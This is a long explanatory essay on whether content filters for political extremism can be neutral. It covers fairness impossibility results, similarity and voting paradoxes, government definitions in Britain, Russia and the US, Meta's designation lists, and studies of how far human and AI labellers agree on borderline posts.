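Other researchers have looked for ways to satisfy more of the conditions. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) argues against citing the theorems as a reason to give up on balancing the conditions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a method that keeps the scores calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates across groups, and demonstrates it on COMPAS. The identity still applies to those decisions, so their precision has to differ between groups. A platform that used the method would have to explain to one party why a larger share of the flags on its posts were wrong.

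*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proposes taking a random share of the group that the software predicts better and replacing each individual prediction with the group's average. On a platform, this would mean giving some of a party's posts, chosen at random, the same score regardless of their text. This makes the groups' average errors more equal, but the paper acknowledges that people may find it hard to accept such a decision in their own case.

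*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) includes a proof that removing every clue to the author's party before the software scores a post would also remove the evidence of extremism. Suppose 2% of party A's posts and 1% of party B's are violations, and the word "rope" appears in a share *r* of violating posts and a share *s* of permitted ones, whichever party the author supports. The word then appears in 0.02*r* + 0.98*s* of party A's posts and 0.01*r* + 0.99*s* of party B's. These are equal only if *r* equals *s*, in which case the word doesn't help to find violations. If *r* is greater than *s*, the word is evidence of a violation, but it is also more common in party A's posts and therefore a faint clue to the author's party.

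Base rates might change, because people respond to enforcement. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply and a designer who sets the stakes as well as the classifier. In this model, equal precision and equal error rates can be achieved together. The identity still holds, so the base rates must have become equal unless the classifier no longer makes false accusations. A platform might equalize base rates by deterring violations in both parties, but if this required heavier penalties for one party's supporters, the platform would again be giving up neutral application.

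### Disputed definitions and disputed base rates

All of this assumes that everyone accepts the definition. If they don't, they will also disagree about the base rates, and so about whether the filter is biased.

Suppose half of party A's 20,000 violating posts count as extremist only because they call for parliament to overrule the constitutional court. Party A's supporters regard these posts as arguments for democratic reform. By their definition, 1% of party A's posts are extremist, the same as for party B. Suppose also that 8,000 of the filter's 16,000 correct flags in party A were of these disputed posts. The filter's decisions are the same, but by the supporters' definition it has 12,000 wrong flags in party A instead of 4,000. Its precision there is 40%, and its false positive rate is 1.2%, six times party B's.

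Party B's supporters find that the filter is equally precise for both parties and that the gap in its error rates is unavoidable. Party A's supporters, whose arithmetic is also correct, find that the base rates are equal, so the theorems don't justify the gap. They also find that the filter does worse for them on both precision and false positives.

Chouldechova raises a milder version of this problem, which arises because the COMPAS data record new arrests instead of new offences. US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants with no recorded new arrest probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, measurements of fairness will be misleading. But whether a defendant reoffended is a matter of fact that better records would help researchers establish, whereas they would not settle whether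 a campaign against a court is extremist.

An operator could also equalise the base rates by widening or narrowing the definition until each party had the same share of violations. The theorems would then allow every kind of equality at once, but only because the operator had chosen the definition to suit the result. A hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, described in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), gives some reason to distrust this kind of equality. The researchers resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then seemed to show parity, but data from audit studies, which test how employers respond to comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

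### Sorting posts by similarity

If people can't agree on a definition of extremism, a platform might try to manage without one. It could use software to group similar posts, then remove any post grouped with known extremist material. The sorting would seem not to depend on anyone's politics.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that undermines this idea. Suppose there are three posts: a threat by a supporter of party A, a threat by a supporter of party B, and a cake recipe. If any selection of posts counts as a category, there are eight possible categories, including the empty one and the one that contains everything. Two of these contain both threats, the category of just those two posts and the category of all three. Two also contain both the recipe and the threat by party A's supporter. With *n* posts, any two share 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> categories, whatever their content. Watanabe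 called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

A threat resembles another threat more than it resembles a recipe, so something in the reasoning must be wrong. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, lists the assumptions needed to get from the count to the conclusion that all things resemble each other equally. One is that every possible category corresponds to a genuine property. Another is that resemblance depends on how many properties two things share. Blumson rejects the second, arguing that some properties matter more than others. "Is a threat" should carry a lot of weight, and "is either party A's threat or a cake recipe" should carry hardly any.

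Once there are weights, the two threats come out as similar again, but there are different accounts of where the weights come from. According to Blumson, the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that they reflect what people find important, while David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, derives them from simplicity, so that a category counts for more if a shorter computer program can pick it out. Simple categories aren't always useful, even though simplicity seems politically neutral. For example, "contains the word rope" is a very simple category, but it would group text from a lynch mob with text from a sailing club.

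Labelled examples don't remove the need for weights either. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped the ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits two incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, a training set of threats collected before December fits the rule "remove threats" and the rule "remove threats until December and recipes afterwards" equally well. Developers don't worry about the second rule because their software favours simpler ones.

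The theorem implies that a classifier has to favour some features over others, so nobody can build one that is free of assumptions. Machine-learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias, but it need not favour a political party. For example, a developer can give a lot of weight to whether a post names a time and place for violence, and none to whether it names a politician. Some weightings are also better than others, because people who agree on what a threat is can test which of two filters finds more threats. Once the developer has fixed the weights, the similarity of two posts depends on their content.

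Still, choosing the weights means choosing what the filter will treat as similar. For threats, this is fairly uncontroversial. For extremism, someone has to decide whether a call to weaken the courts is more like a call to abolish elections or a call to reform the tax system, which raises the same dispute as defining extremism.

### Putting the definition to a vote

Another option is to let raters vote. Suppose the policy defines an extremist post as one that (1) promotes violence and (2) does so for a political aim. Three raters consider the post about bringing rope to the county hall. Ana thinks the writer is planning a lynching over a private feud. Ben thinks the gathering is a political protest and the rope is for a banner. Chloe thinks it is a political lynching. The form asks about the aim of the gathering whether or not the rater sees violence in it, so that the two questions stay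 separate.

| | Promotes violence? | Political aim? | Extremist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater has applied the definition correctly. Yet the majority finds that the post promotes violence, that it has a political aim, and that it isn't extremist, which contradicts the definition.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure for turning individual judgments into collective ones can meet three conditions and also guarantee that the collective judgments are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. The procedure must work for every combination of judgments in which each person is consistent. It must give every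 person equal weight. And it must decide every question in the same way, based only on people's answers to that question.

Platforms can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. The simplest ways are to have raters vote on the two parts and derive the conclusion from the results, or to have them vote only on the conclusion. The first procedure removes the rope post and the second leaves it up, even though the raters and their answers are the same. A specification of "three raters, majority rules" is therefore incomplete, because it omits what the raters vote on, which can decide whether a post is removed.

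Voting on the parts removes every post that voting on the conclusion would remove, because anyone who finds a post extremist has accepted both parts. It can also remove considerably more borderline posts. If each of the three raters has a 60% chance of accepting each part, and all these judgments are independent, voting on the parts removes 42% of such posts and voting on the conclusion removes 30%. With a three-part definition, voting on the parts can even remove a post that none of the three raters considers extremist. List and Pettit give an example with the same structure, in which three workers all oppose giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, but a majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so.

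There are other ways to avoid the contradiction. A senior moderator could settle the contradictory cases, but then the raters would not all have equal weight. The platform could require unanimity and leave everything else undecided, which in practice probably means leaving it up. The contradiction also doesn't arise if the raters differ only in strictness, so that a stricter rater accepts everything a more lenient one accepts. Majority voting then gives the judgments of the rater in the middle. Ana and Ben don't meet this condition because each is strict about a different part.

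### Does it follow that no filter can be neutral?

These results prove that neutral filters are impossible only if we assume that a neutral filter must have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal detection rates all at once. That assumption is a claim about what neutrality means, and no theorem supports it. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude more modestly that, outside the special cases, somebody can always make a natural criticism of the scores as biased. This doesn't mean that every such criticism is a good one.

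A platform can still write a policy that names no party and apply one threshold to everybody. It can also equalise any two of the three measures, at least in principle. It then has to defend its choice of measures, which it can do without mentioning a party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing by what the decision does to people. If a positive result only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. If it leads to detention, false positives matter more, because each one means an innocent person is locked up. By the same reasoning, a filter that deletes posts should probably have equal false positive rates, while one that refers posts to a human reviewer has more reason to equalise false negative rates.

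A party whose supporters break the policy more often gains from equal false positive rates, while its opponents gain from equal precision, so each can be expected to defend the measure that suits it as a matter of principle. A platform can also take advantage of the choice by publishing only the measure on which it looks fair.

The theorems also don't show that all filters are equally biased. Suppose another filter catches 80% of each party's violations but wrongly flags 24,000 of party A's posts and 2,000 of party B's. Its false positive rate is twelve times as high for party A, and the difference in base rates accounts for only a factor of two. Its precision is 40% for party A and 80% for party B. Party A does worse on both measures, so the operator can't defend the filter by choosing one measure over the other.

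Suppose a third filter has the same 80% detection and 98% precision for both parties. It wrongly flags about 330 of party A's posts and 160 of party B's. The ratio is still two to one and, by the identity, it must stay there as long as precision and detection are equal for both parties. But the total number of wrongful flags falls from 6,000 with the original filter to fewer than 500.

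## How governments and platforms have written the definition down

None of these calculations can start until somebody has written a definition. Governments, scholars and platforms have all done so, and the simplest way to compare their texts is to run the same cases through each. Suppose a moderator has to judge three people:

- The leader of a revolutionary party wants to replace parliament with workers' councils. The leader rejects violence and plans to make the change after winning an election.
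- A preacher wants one region of the country to become an independent religious state where only believers may hold office. The preacher also rejects violence, and is asking for a referendum.
- A student supports rebels who have taken up arms against a dictator abroad, and posts that they are right to shoot the dictator's soldiers.

### Three definitions and three hard cases

The British government's text is the longest. In the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, extremism is "the promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with one of three aims:

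- to "negate or destroy" other people's fundamental rights and freedoms;
- to "undermine, overturn or replace" the UK's parliamentary democracy or democratic rights;
- to "intentionally create a permissive environment" in which others can do either of those things.

Twelve examples of behaviour follow, from glorifying violence against officials to giving extremists an uncritical platform, and the list is not exhaustive. Further notes narrow the definition. "Intolerance" means an actively repressive approach, so strong dislike isn't enough. They exclude lawful protest, comedy, campaigns to change the law, and parties that seek constitutional change "through democratic means". Officials should look first for a person's intention and, if that is unclear, for a pattern, typically three or more instances of extreme behaviour within six months.

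This number leaves more to judgment than Facebook's three-out-of-four test for threats, because an official must decide that each instance is extreme before counting it. The guidance also says that the measure must be flexible. The number describes a person's conduct over months, whereas a filter is often applied to a single post.

The party leader wants to replace parliamentary democracy, which is one of the listed aims, but the exception for democratic means probably applies. Gallie thought people would never stop disputing questions like whether voters can democratically abolish parliament. The preacher may lawfully campaign for a referendum. But barring unbelievers from office would take away their right to stand in elections, which a footnote lists as a democratic right, so the text supports either answer. The student is probably not an extremist, because the rebels threaten a foreign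 dictatorship rather than British democracy.

J. M. Berger, who studies extremist movements, bases his definition in *Extremism* (2018) on groups instead of constitutions. He calls the group a person belongs to the in-group and the people it excludes the out-group. By his definition, an extremist believes that the in-group's "success or survival" will always require "hostile action against an out-group", whatever the circumstances. Hostile action can be anything from verbal abuse to genocide. A football team can win without sabotaging its rivals, so wanting to beat them isn't extremist. War isn't automatically extremist either, though a genocidal war is.

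Under this definition, the party leader is an extremist only if the party regards some class of people as permanent enemies. The preacher probably is one, because Berger's definition covers laws that target an out-group's identity, such as the Jim Crow laws that segregated black Americans. The student probably isn't, because the rebels will no longer need to shoot soldiers once the dictator falls.

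The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid defines extremism relative to the political mainstream. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) reproduces his 2013 definition with small changes. In this version, extremism is political expression, usually from the far left or far right, that is "not acceptable to the more moderate mainstream of political life" in a democratic society. Extremist groups "tend to" have nine traits, including being anti-constitutional, fanatical, authoritarian and ready to use any means. They also prefer "violence over persuasion, uniformity over diversity, unity over pluralism and orders over dialogue".

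The words "tend to" leave open how many traits are enough. The party leader is anti-constitutional and far from the mainstream, but prefers persuasion to violence. *Violent and Non-Violent Extremism* (Schmid, 2014) rejects the idea that non-violent extremists form a separate and more acceptable category. It allows for principled non-violence in Gandhi's tradition, which it distinguishes from militancy that is merely "not (yet) violent". A moderator would therefore have to predict what the party will do if it loses the election. The preacher shows more of the traits and is probably an extremist. The student is hard to place because the definition is written for democratic societies, and the student lives in one but the rebels don't.

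| | UK government | Berger | Schmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leader | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on a prediction |
| Preacher | Arguable | Probably | Probably |
| Student | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

The answers differ mainly because the definitions protect different things. The British text protects individual rights and a particular system of government, Berger's protects out-groups, and Schmid's protects the habits of democratic politics. Choosing among them is therefore political, even though none of them names a party.

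The answers under the British definition also depend heavily on its exceptions, which are easy to leave out. Nikolaev and Mattheis omitted them when they gave the definition to AI models, using only the opening sentence and the three aims. Under that shortened version, the party leader looks much more like an extremist.

Definitions also differ on whether a government can be extremist. Schmid (2013), in *Radicalisation, De-Radicalisation, Counter-Radicalisation*, argues that extremism can be properly assessed only in relation to mainstream politics. A movement that wins power and becomes the mainstream would then stop being extremist without changing its beliefs. Berger's definition covers states as well as movements, and in The MIT Press Reader's *Anatomy of Extremism*, Berger applied it to the conduct of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in Minnesota. The agency's supporters could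 reply that it enforces rules about behaviour, which Berger allows every society to do. The dispute would then be over whether the government is really targeting an out-group, and Berger concedes that questions of intent leave grey areas.

### Britain's stalled bill and its second attempt

Before 2024, British officials used a much shorter definition from the 2011 version of Prevent, the government's programme for keeping people out of terrorism. Withers' *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024), a law firm's guide, quotes it as "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values". Those values included tolerance and respect between people of different faiths and beliefs, as well as democracy, personal freedom and the rule of law. The definition also covered calls for the death of British soldiers. Under this wording, making a speech would be enough to make the party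 leader and the preacher extremists, while the student would count as one only if British troops were fighting on the dictator's side.

In 2015 the government proposed a law to restrict extremists' activities through banning orders, closure orders and "extremism disruption orders". These would be civil orders, which need less proof than a criminal conviction, but anyone who broke one would commit a crime. A loose definition would therefore have mattered far more in this law than it did in advice to schools and councils.

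Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the responsible minister, Karen Bradley, in June 2016, and its *Oral evidence* (2016) records two awkward examples. Harriet Harman, the committee's chair, did not tolerate homophobic beliefs, so she appeared to be an extremist under a definition that required tolerance of different beliefs. Another member, Mark Pritchard, asked about believers who preach that theirs is the only true religion. Bradley answered that governments would have solved the problem years ago if it were easy, and added that a narrow definition has the opposite problem, because people can easily escape it by changing what they do.

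The committee concluded, as Law & Religion UK's *Joint Committee on Human Rights reports on counter-extremism policies* (2016) reports, that ministers had given no sign of having a "sufficiently precise definition" of non-violent extremism or of British values. It expected officials either to aim the law at Muslims, which would not be neutral, or to use it indiscriminately against religious conservatives who encouraged no violence, including evangelical Christians and Orthodox Jews. The second use might be even-handed, but the definition would still catch the wrong people. The committee thought another consultation would be futile without a clear legal definition. The government never introduced the bill.

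Some of these objections no longer apply under the 2024 text. Harman's dislike of homophobia is not "actively repressive", and simply holding a belief is never extremism, so a preacher may claim to have the only true religion. But the text is guidance to help departments avoid funding extremists or giving them a platform, and it acknowledges that most extremist activity is legal. If an official misapplies it, a group may lose a grant or a meeting, whereas a filter that misapplies the same words deletes what people have written. A definition can therefore be precise enough to guide officials but too loose for a filter.

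People have kept trying to change its scope. A Home Office review leaked in early 2025 urged the government to cover extreme misogyny, environmental extremism and Hindu nationalism, among other things, according to Small Wars Journal. It also listed pro-Khalistan extremism, whose supporters want an independent Sikh state and so somewhat resemble the preacher. Ministers rejected the wider approach, as The Christian Institute's *Govt rebuffs civil service calls to broaden extremism definition* reported with approval. But *Redefining Extremism* (2024), from the defence think tank RUSI, makes a case for revising definitions when the context changes considerably, and notes that Islamic State was only beginning to emerge when officials wrote the 2011 text. Even if a filter's operator accepts this, it still has to tell users which version applied on the day they posted.

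In March 2026 the UK's Labour government kept its Conservative predecessor's 2024 definition of extremism. Its Social Cohesion Action Plan, formally titled *Protecting What Matters*, restates the definition and says the previous government never properly embedded it. The plan promises new training and guidance so that officials and police understand extremism consistently. It also promises an annual "State of Extremism" report, which will be organised around Islamism, the extreme right and the extreme left, although the definition itself names no ideology. The first report should appear by the end of 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

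Looser language remains in use alongside the 2024 definition. Dickinson (2026), in *What the government's Social Cohesion Action Plan means for universities and students*, notes that the plan's passage on universities comes almost word for word from existing Prevent guidance. Under that passage, universities should watch for non-violent extremism, including "certain divisive or intolerant narratives" with a reasonable link to terrorism. An official could apply that phrase to speech that the 2024 definition excludes.

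A minister confirmed in the Commons in June 2026 that extremism is still not a crime in Britain, according to Westminster Brief. An MP had asked for a way to designate domestic extremist groups, even though a definition of extremism was already in place.

### Russia's long definition

The British bill stalled because nobody could make the definition precise, but Russia passed a law without a precise definition. *On Countering Extremist Activities* (2002), as amended to October 2020, defines extremism as any of thirteen kinds of activity. These include violent acts, such as violently obstructing an election, and acts that don't involve force, such as inciting "social, racial, national or religious strife" or promoting the superiority of people of one religion. The list also includes knowingly and publicly making a false accusation that a senior official has committed extremist crimes.

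This law's item on changing the constitution does not cover the party leader, because it requires force, but talking about class struggle might count as inciting "social strife". The preacher would likely count as an extremist, because the law covers attempts to separate territory from Russia and public calls for them. Whether the student does too depends on whether the authorities regard the rebels as terrorists, since the law treats publicly justifying terrorism as extremism.

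The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined Russia's extremism law in 2012. It concluded, as summarised in its *Russia*, that the wording was so broad and imprecise that it gave officials too much discretion and led to arbitrary decisions. It also found that some of the activities the law covered involved no violence, and that people could not always tell what they had to avoid doing. Russian officials replied that Supreme Court guidelines and good faith would prevent abuse, but the Commission did not think this was enough.

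Later cases support this. In 2015 a court on the island of Sakhalin declared a book containing quotations from the Quran extremist. After an outcry, parliament exempted the Bible, the Quran, the Tanakh (the Hebrew scriptures) and the Kangyur (a Tibetan Buddhist canon). The exemption left open what counts as a Bible, and in 2017 another court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' translation after experts advised that it wasn't one. Russia's Supreme Court had outlawed the Witnesses' organisation that spring, although the Witnesses are pacifists. Courts later applied the extremist label to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, to Facebook's owner Meta, and to an "international LGBT movement" that had no membership or leaders.

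Russian courts are not independent of the government, so a better definition might not have restrained them. But the law shows that a detailed definition can still be imprecise. A definition with thirteen items can leave more to an official's judgement than a definition with one, if several of the thirteen depend on a word like "strife".

In a more recent opinion on a similar law, the Venice Commission recommended that the definition of "extremist activity" require clear intent and set a high threshold tied to incitement to violence or comparable harm. The OSCE, a European security organisation, has questioned whether states should have special laws on extremism, given the "inherent difficulty" of defining it and the overlap with ordinary criminal law.

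### American lists of warning signs

The US Constitution's First Amendment prevents the government from banning extremist opinions as such. American definitions therefore mostly guide police, companies and the public on whom to watch, and they have changed sharply depending on who wrote them.

In March 2009 the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office circulated a *Domestic Extremism Lexicon* to police. It had entries for anarchist, animal rights and right-wing extremists. The entry on right-wing extremism mentioned single-issue movements, such as those opposed to abortion or immigration. Critics objected that millions of peaceful people held those opinions. The department withdrew the lexicon within weeks and said it had been released without proper authorisation.

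Private definitions have had similar problems. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organisation that trains police and advises technology companies, kept an online glossary of extremism with more than 1,000 entries, including one on Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation. After Turning Point's founder, Charlie Kirk, was assassinated in September 2025, prominent conservatives attacked the entry. The ADL took down the whole glossary within the month, saying that many entries were out of date and that people had misused others. The FBI's director then ended the bureau's work with the ADL. A platform that had based its policy on the glossary would have lost its definition.

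Also in September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It named anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity among the ideas behind such violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. In December the attorney general, Pam Bondi, followed up by instructing the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts might amount to domestic terrorism.

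Neither the 2009 lexicon nor the 2025 memorandum made an opinion illegal, and the government could say both times that its real concern was violence. But both documents used lawful opinions to describe the kind of person who might become violent. That person might oppose immigration in the 2009 description, or support too much of it in the 2025 one. The party leader, who has never hurt anyone, fits the 2025 description because of anti-capitalism alone.

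### How Meta's rules work

Platforms have faced the same problem with less time for each decision. Klonick's history of Facebook's early moderators shows that the company replaced reliance on their instincts with long rules about things they could check. For extremism, one of the easiest things to check is whether a name is on a list.

Under Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, specialists at the company first compile a list of designated groups and people, using criteria that Meta publishes in outline. Moderators and software then look for posts that help or celebrate anyone on the list, so they don't have to decide for themselves whether a group is extremist.

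Meta treats a group according to the tier it places it in. When Meta published its tiers in 2021, the strictest covered terrorist, hate and criminal organisations, particularly those that harm civilians. A middle tier covered rebel forces that mainly fight armies. A lower tier, which Meta later merged with the middle one, covered militias and conspiracy movements that might lead to violence. Almost any praise of a group in the strictest tier broke the rules, but users could praise a middle-tier group's hospitals, though not its attacks.

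Around the beginning of 2024, Meta replaced its ban on "praise" with a ban on "glorification". A post glorifies a group if it defends the group's violence or hatred as justified, or celebrates that violence or hatred as an achievement. Users may not support listed groups, for example by raising money or recruiting for them, and may not claim to represent them. They may report on listed groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. If a post is about one of the most dangerous groups and the user's purpose is unclear, Meta removes it by default.

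Meta would leave up the party leader's and the preacher's posts, as long as neither person belongs to a listed group or breaks another rule, such as the one on hateful conduct. The student's post breaks the policy if the rebels are on the list, because saying that they are right to shoot soldiers defends their violence. If the rebels aren't listed, this policy doesn't apply.

Meta's treatment of Ukraine's Azov Regiment shows how much can depend on that status. The company had listed Azov, which had far-right origins, as a dangerous organisation. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Meta let users praise Azov's defence of Ukraine while still banning praise of its ideology. In January 2023 it took the regiment off the list. Each change allowed posts that had been banned, and neither required Meta to change its general definition of a dangerous organisation.

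A rule's default for unclear posts also affects what gets removed. In 2020 a Facebook user posted a quotation, attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotion rather than intellect. The user meant it as a comment on Donald Trump's presidency. Facebook removed the post because its rule treated quoting a listed person as support unless the user made their disapproval clear. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, overturned the removal in January 2021.

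### A general category, a word and a symbol

Three changes or disputes show what happens when platforms try to write rules for ideas instead of organisations.

Until March 2019 Facebook banned white supremacy but allowed white nationalism and white separatism. It reasoned that a consistent ban would also cover other nationalist and separatist causes, such as Basque independence, which many people support. It changed the policy after three months of talks with academics and civil rights groups, when it concluded that white nationalism and separatism could not meaningfully be separated from white supremacy and organised hate groups.

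The earlier rule was worded more neutrally, because it treated separatists alike whatever their race. The later one probably fits the facts better, since white separatists want to exclude people by ancestry and most Basque nationalists don't. To get this fit, the company had to judge a particular ideology. It could instead have banned any programme to deny people rights because of their race. That rule would have named no ideology, but moderators would have had to decide which programmes qualified. In June 2019, civil rights auditors engaged by the company complained that the later rule, as first enforced, covered only explicit uses of the two terms, so people could promote the same ideas in other words.

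The Arabic word "shaheed" caused the opposite problem. It is often translated as "martyr", but it can also refer to victims of crime and accidents or soldiers who die in service, and it is a personal name. Meta treated calling a listed person "shaheed" as praise in every case, a rule that moderators could apply consistently. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably led to more removals than any other on its platforms. In March 2024, the Board advised that the rule was causing the removal of news reports, academic discussion and ordinary mourning, mostly by Muslims and Arabic speakers.

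It proposed that Meta remove the word only when the post broke the policy in another way or contained one of a few signals of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a call to take up arms or a reference to a listed attack. Meta accepted this approach later in 2024. Moderators can still check the new rule, but it tests for evidence closer to what the policy is meant to prevent. It isn't perfect, because a mourner may post a picture of a dead fighter with a rifle.

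In June 2025 the Board decided three cases about symbols. Some posts used the Odal rune, an ancient letter that the Nazis adopted, and another used the kolovrat, a spinning-wheel design popular with both Slavic pagans and neo-Nazis. Meta keeps an internal list of symbols it associates with dangerous organisations. The Board asked Meta to explain publicly how it adds symbols to the list, to publish its definition of a "reference" to a listed organisation, and to create a system for detecting when a banned symbol is causing a surge of wrongful removals. Without such checks, any extremist group could adopt a traditional symbol and so make it unusable for everyone else.

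### What designation lists gain and what they import

Lists are attractive because two moderators with different politics can both see whether a movement is on the list, even if they never agree whether it is extremist. A designation list also gives a company some legal protection, since US law makes it a crime to knowingly give material support to a foreign terrorist organisation. And specialists can spend days researching a group before listing it, so a moderator who may have less than a minute for a post doesn't have to assess the group.

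The gain in reliability covers only part of the decision. Moderators still have to recognise glorification and identify the group when a post mentions it by nickname. Meta keeps the list secret, so outsiders can't check much of this, and users can't read the most important part of the rule they have to follow. In the Goebbels case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the list, or at least illustrative examples. Meta has argued that publication could endanger its employees and help listed groups evade the policy.

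The Intercept published a leaked copy of the list in October 2021. It contained more than 4,000 people and groups, and nearly 1,000 of its terrorism entries gave a US government sanctions list as their source. Relying on sanctions lists is convenient for an American company, but the US government compiles them for diplomatic and financial reasons as well as to describe violence. A person or group can stay on them long after most people have stopped regarding them as extremist, as the ANC's history shows.

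A group can also come off a list quickly. The Syrian Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and formed a government. The United States revoked the group's designation as a foreign terrorist organisation in July 2025. On a platform that copied the American list, praise for the group's victory would have broken the rules in June but not in August. The platform's decisions would have been reliable in both months, but they would have followed American foreign policy.

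Platforms' early moderation rules also included political positions taken from other governments. Under a Facebook manual that a contractor leaked in 2012, moderators had to escalate attacks on Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and support for the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Instagram later removed a US user's question about the solitary confinement of the PKK's imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan, as support for a dangerous person. While the Oversight Board was considering the case, Meta discovered that it had written guidance in 2017 allowing such discussion. It had kept its list of dangerous people when it moved to a new review system, but had lost the guidance for three years.

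A list also misses anyone who isn't on it. When technology companies began sharing signatures of terrorist videos, they limited the database largely to groups on a United Nations sanctions list, because governments that disagreed about much else had agreed on those names. That list is mainly jihadist groups. The Christchurch gunman belonged to no listed organisation, and the companies had to add special procedures for footage of such attacks. Nikolaev and Mattheis found no jihadist propaganda among the documents they read from AI training data, and they suggest that strict enforcement of lists focused on jihadism may be one reason for its absence.

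The gap affects some political groups more than others. Groups with a name, a leader and a flag are easy to list, but loose online movements are much harder, and in Western countries many of them are on the far right. Governments are also more likely to list separatists who have fought an ally than separatists who have fought a hostile government.

A list of groups can't be neutral in its wording, because it consists of names, but it is easier to apply neutrally, because the same test applies to every post about a listed group. Whether its justification is neutral depends on how the groups were chosen, so an operator that wants to defend the list has to publish the criteria and apply them to groups that its own government likes.

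### Borderline content

Some posts will fall just outside any definition an operator writes, and platforms call these borderline content. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in 2018 that posts attract more engagement as they approach the limit of what the rules allow, wherever that limit is. Moving the limit wouldn't help, because users would then post close to the new one. The company responded by showing such posts to fewer people. YouTube announced a similar policy in January 2019 and said it would affect less than 1% of its videos.

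Demotion is milder than deletion, and it suits a vague concept because a post that is almost extremist can receive a lesser penalty. But demotion needs a definition too. If a filter removes posts that score 0.6 or more and demotes others that score above 0.5, a post scoring 0.49 becomes a borderline case for demotion. The operator has to justify two thresholds, and the lower one divides speech that the rules permit. Users have often been unable to contest demotions because they didn't know about them. The Digital Services Act now generally requires platforms to give users reasons when they demote posts for breaking the law or the platform's terms.

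The documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis examined show two sources of borderline cases. One text presented right-wing extremist ideas as ordinary opinion. The researchers note that authors often write such material to avoid breaking any rule. With a sharper rule, these authors would mostly learn how far they could go. Four other texts were heated discussions of local politics outside Europe and North America. The researchers could not tell whether these were extremist without knowing more about the places and people involved. A moderator from the relevant country might have classified those four quickly, but would have had no advantage in classifying the first.

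## Whether people given the same definition agree

A definition can look exact and still leave its readers to decide most of the hard cases. Few researchers have measured how often people agree when given the same definition of extremism. Most of the evidence comes from related categories, mainly hate speech, which has a similarly unclear boundary.

### Experts on borderline posts

Ferrara (2026), in *Manufactured Divisiveness*, studied 25 million tweets from seven influence campaigns that a Twitter archive attributes to governments. To test human judgement, Ferrara assembled 102 posts, deliberately including many near the line between divisive politics and hate. Three experts independently decided whether each post contained hostile or divisive targeting of an out-group. All three agreed on 63% of the posts, and pairwise kappa was between 0.37 and 0.50.

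The experts flagged 30, 34 and 42 posts, but differences in strictness can't fully explain their disagreement. If all 30 posts flagged by one expert had been among the 42 flagged by another, those two would have differed on only 12 posts, and their kappa would have been about 0.75. No pair's kappa was above 0.50, so the experts must also have disagreed about which posts were worse, or been inconsistent in their own answers. A platform can correct for strictness by moving a threshold, but that wouldn't fix either of these problems.

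Ferrara also gave the posts to nineteen AI models. The best reached a kappa of 0.601 against the experts' majority judgment, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had a kappa of 0.71 with one expert but only 0.36 and 0.48 with the other two. A newer model might predict the majority better, but it would still contradict at least one expert on more than a third of the posts, because the experts disagreed with each other on those posts.

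Ordinary posts are much easier to agree on. Ferrara's filter, built on a small language model, had a kappa of 0.82 with a human labeler on 100 randomly drawn posts, but only 0.44 with the expert majority on the borderline set. Ferrara warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the posts and the people labeling them both differed. Still, a high kappa on a random sample is weak evidence of agreement on the posts that people will argue over.

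Larger collections show disagreement in the same place. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a public dataset in which annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. In a separate test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hateful and 35.5% of those labelled normal. Some of this disagreement comes from the categories themselves, because "offensive" lies between the other two and annotators can confuse it with either. But on 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, all the annotators considered the post at least offensive and disagreed only on whether it was hateful.

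In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers applied Twitter's own rules to 540,000 tweets, with three people judging each one. They agreed only moderately about where hate begins, and agreed most about its more extreme forms. This gives some support to tying extremism to violence, if the extreme forms are mainly the violent ones.

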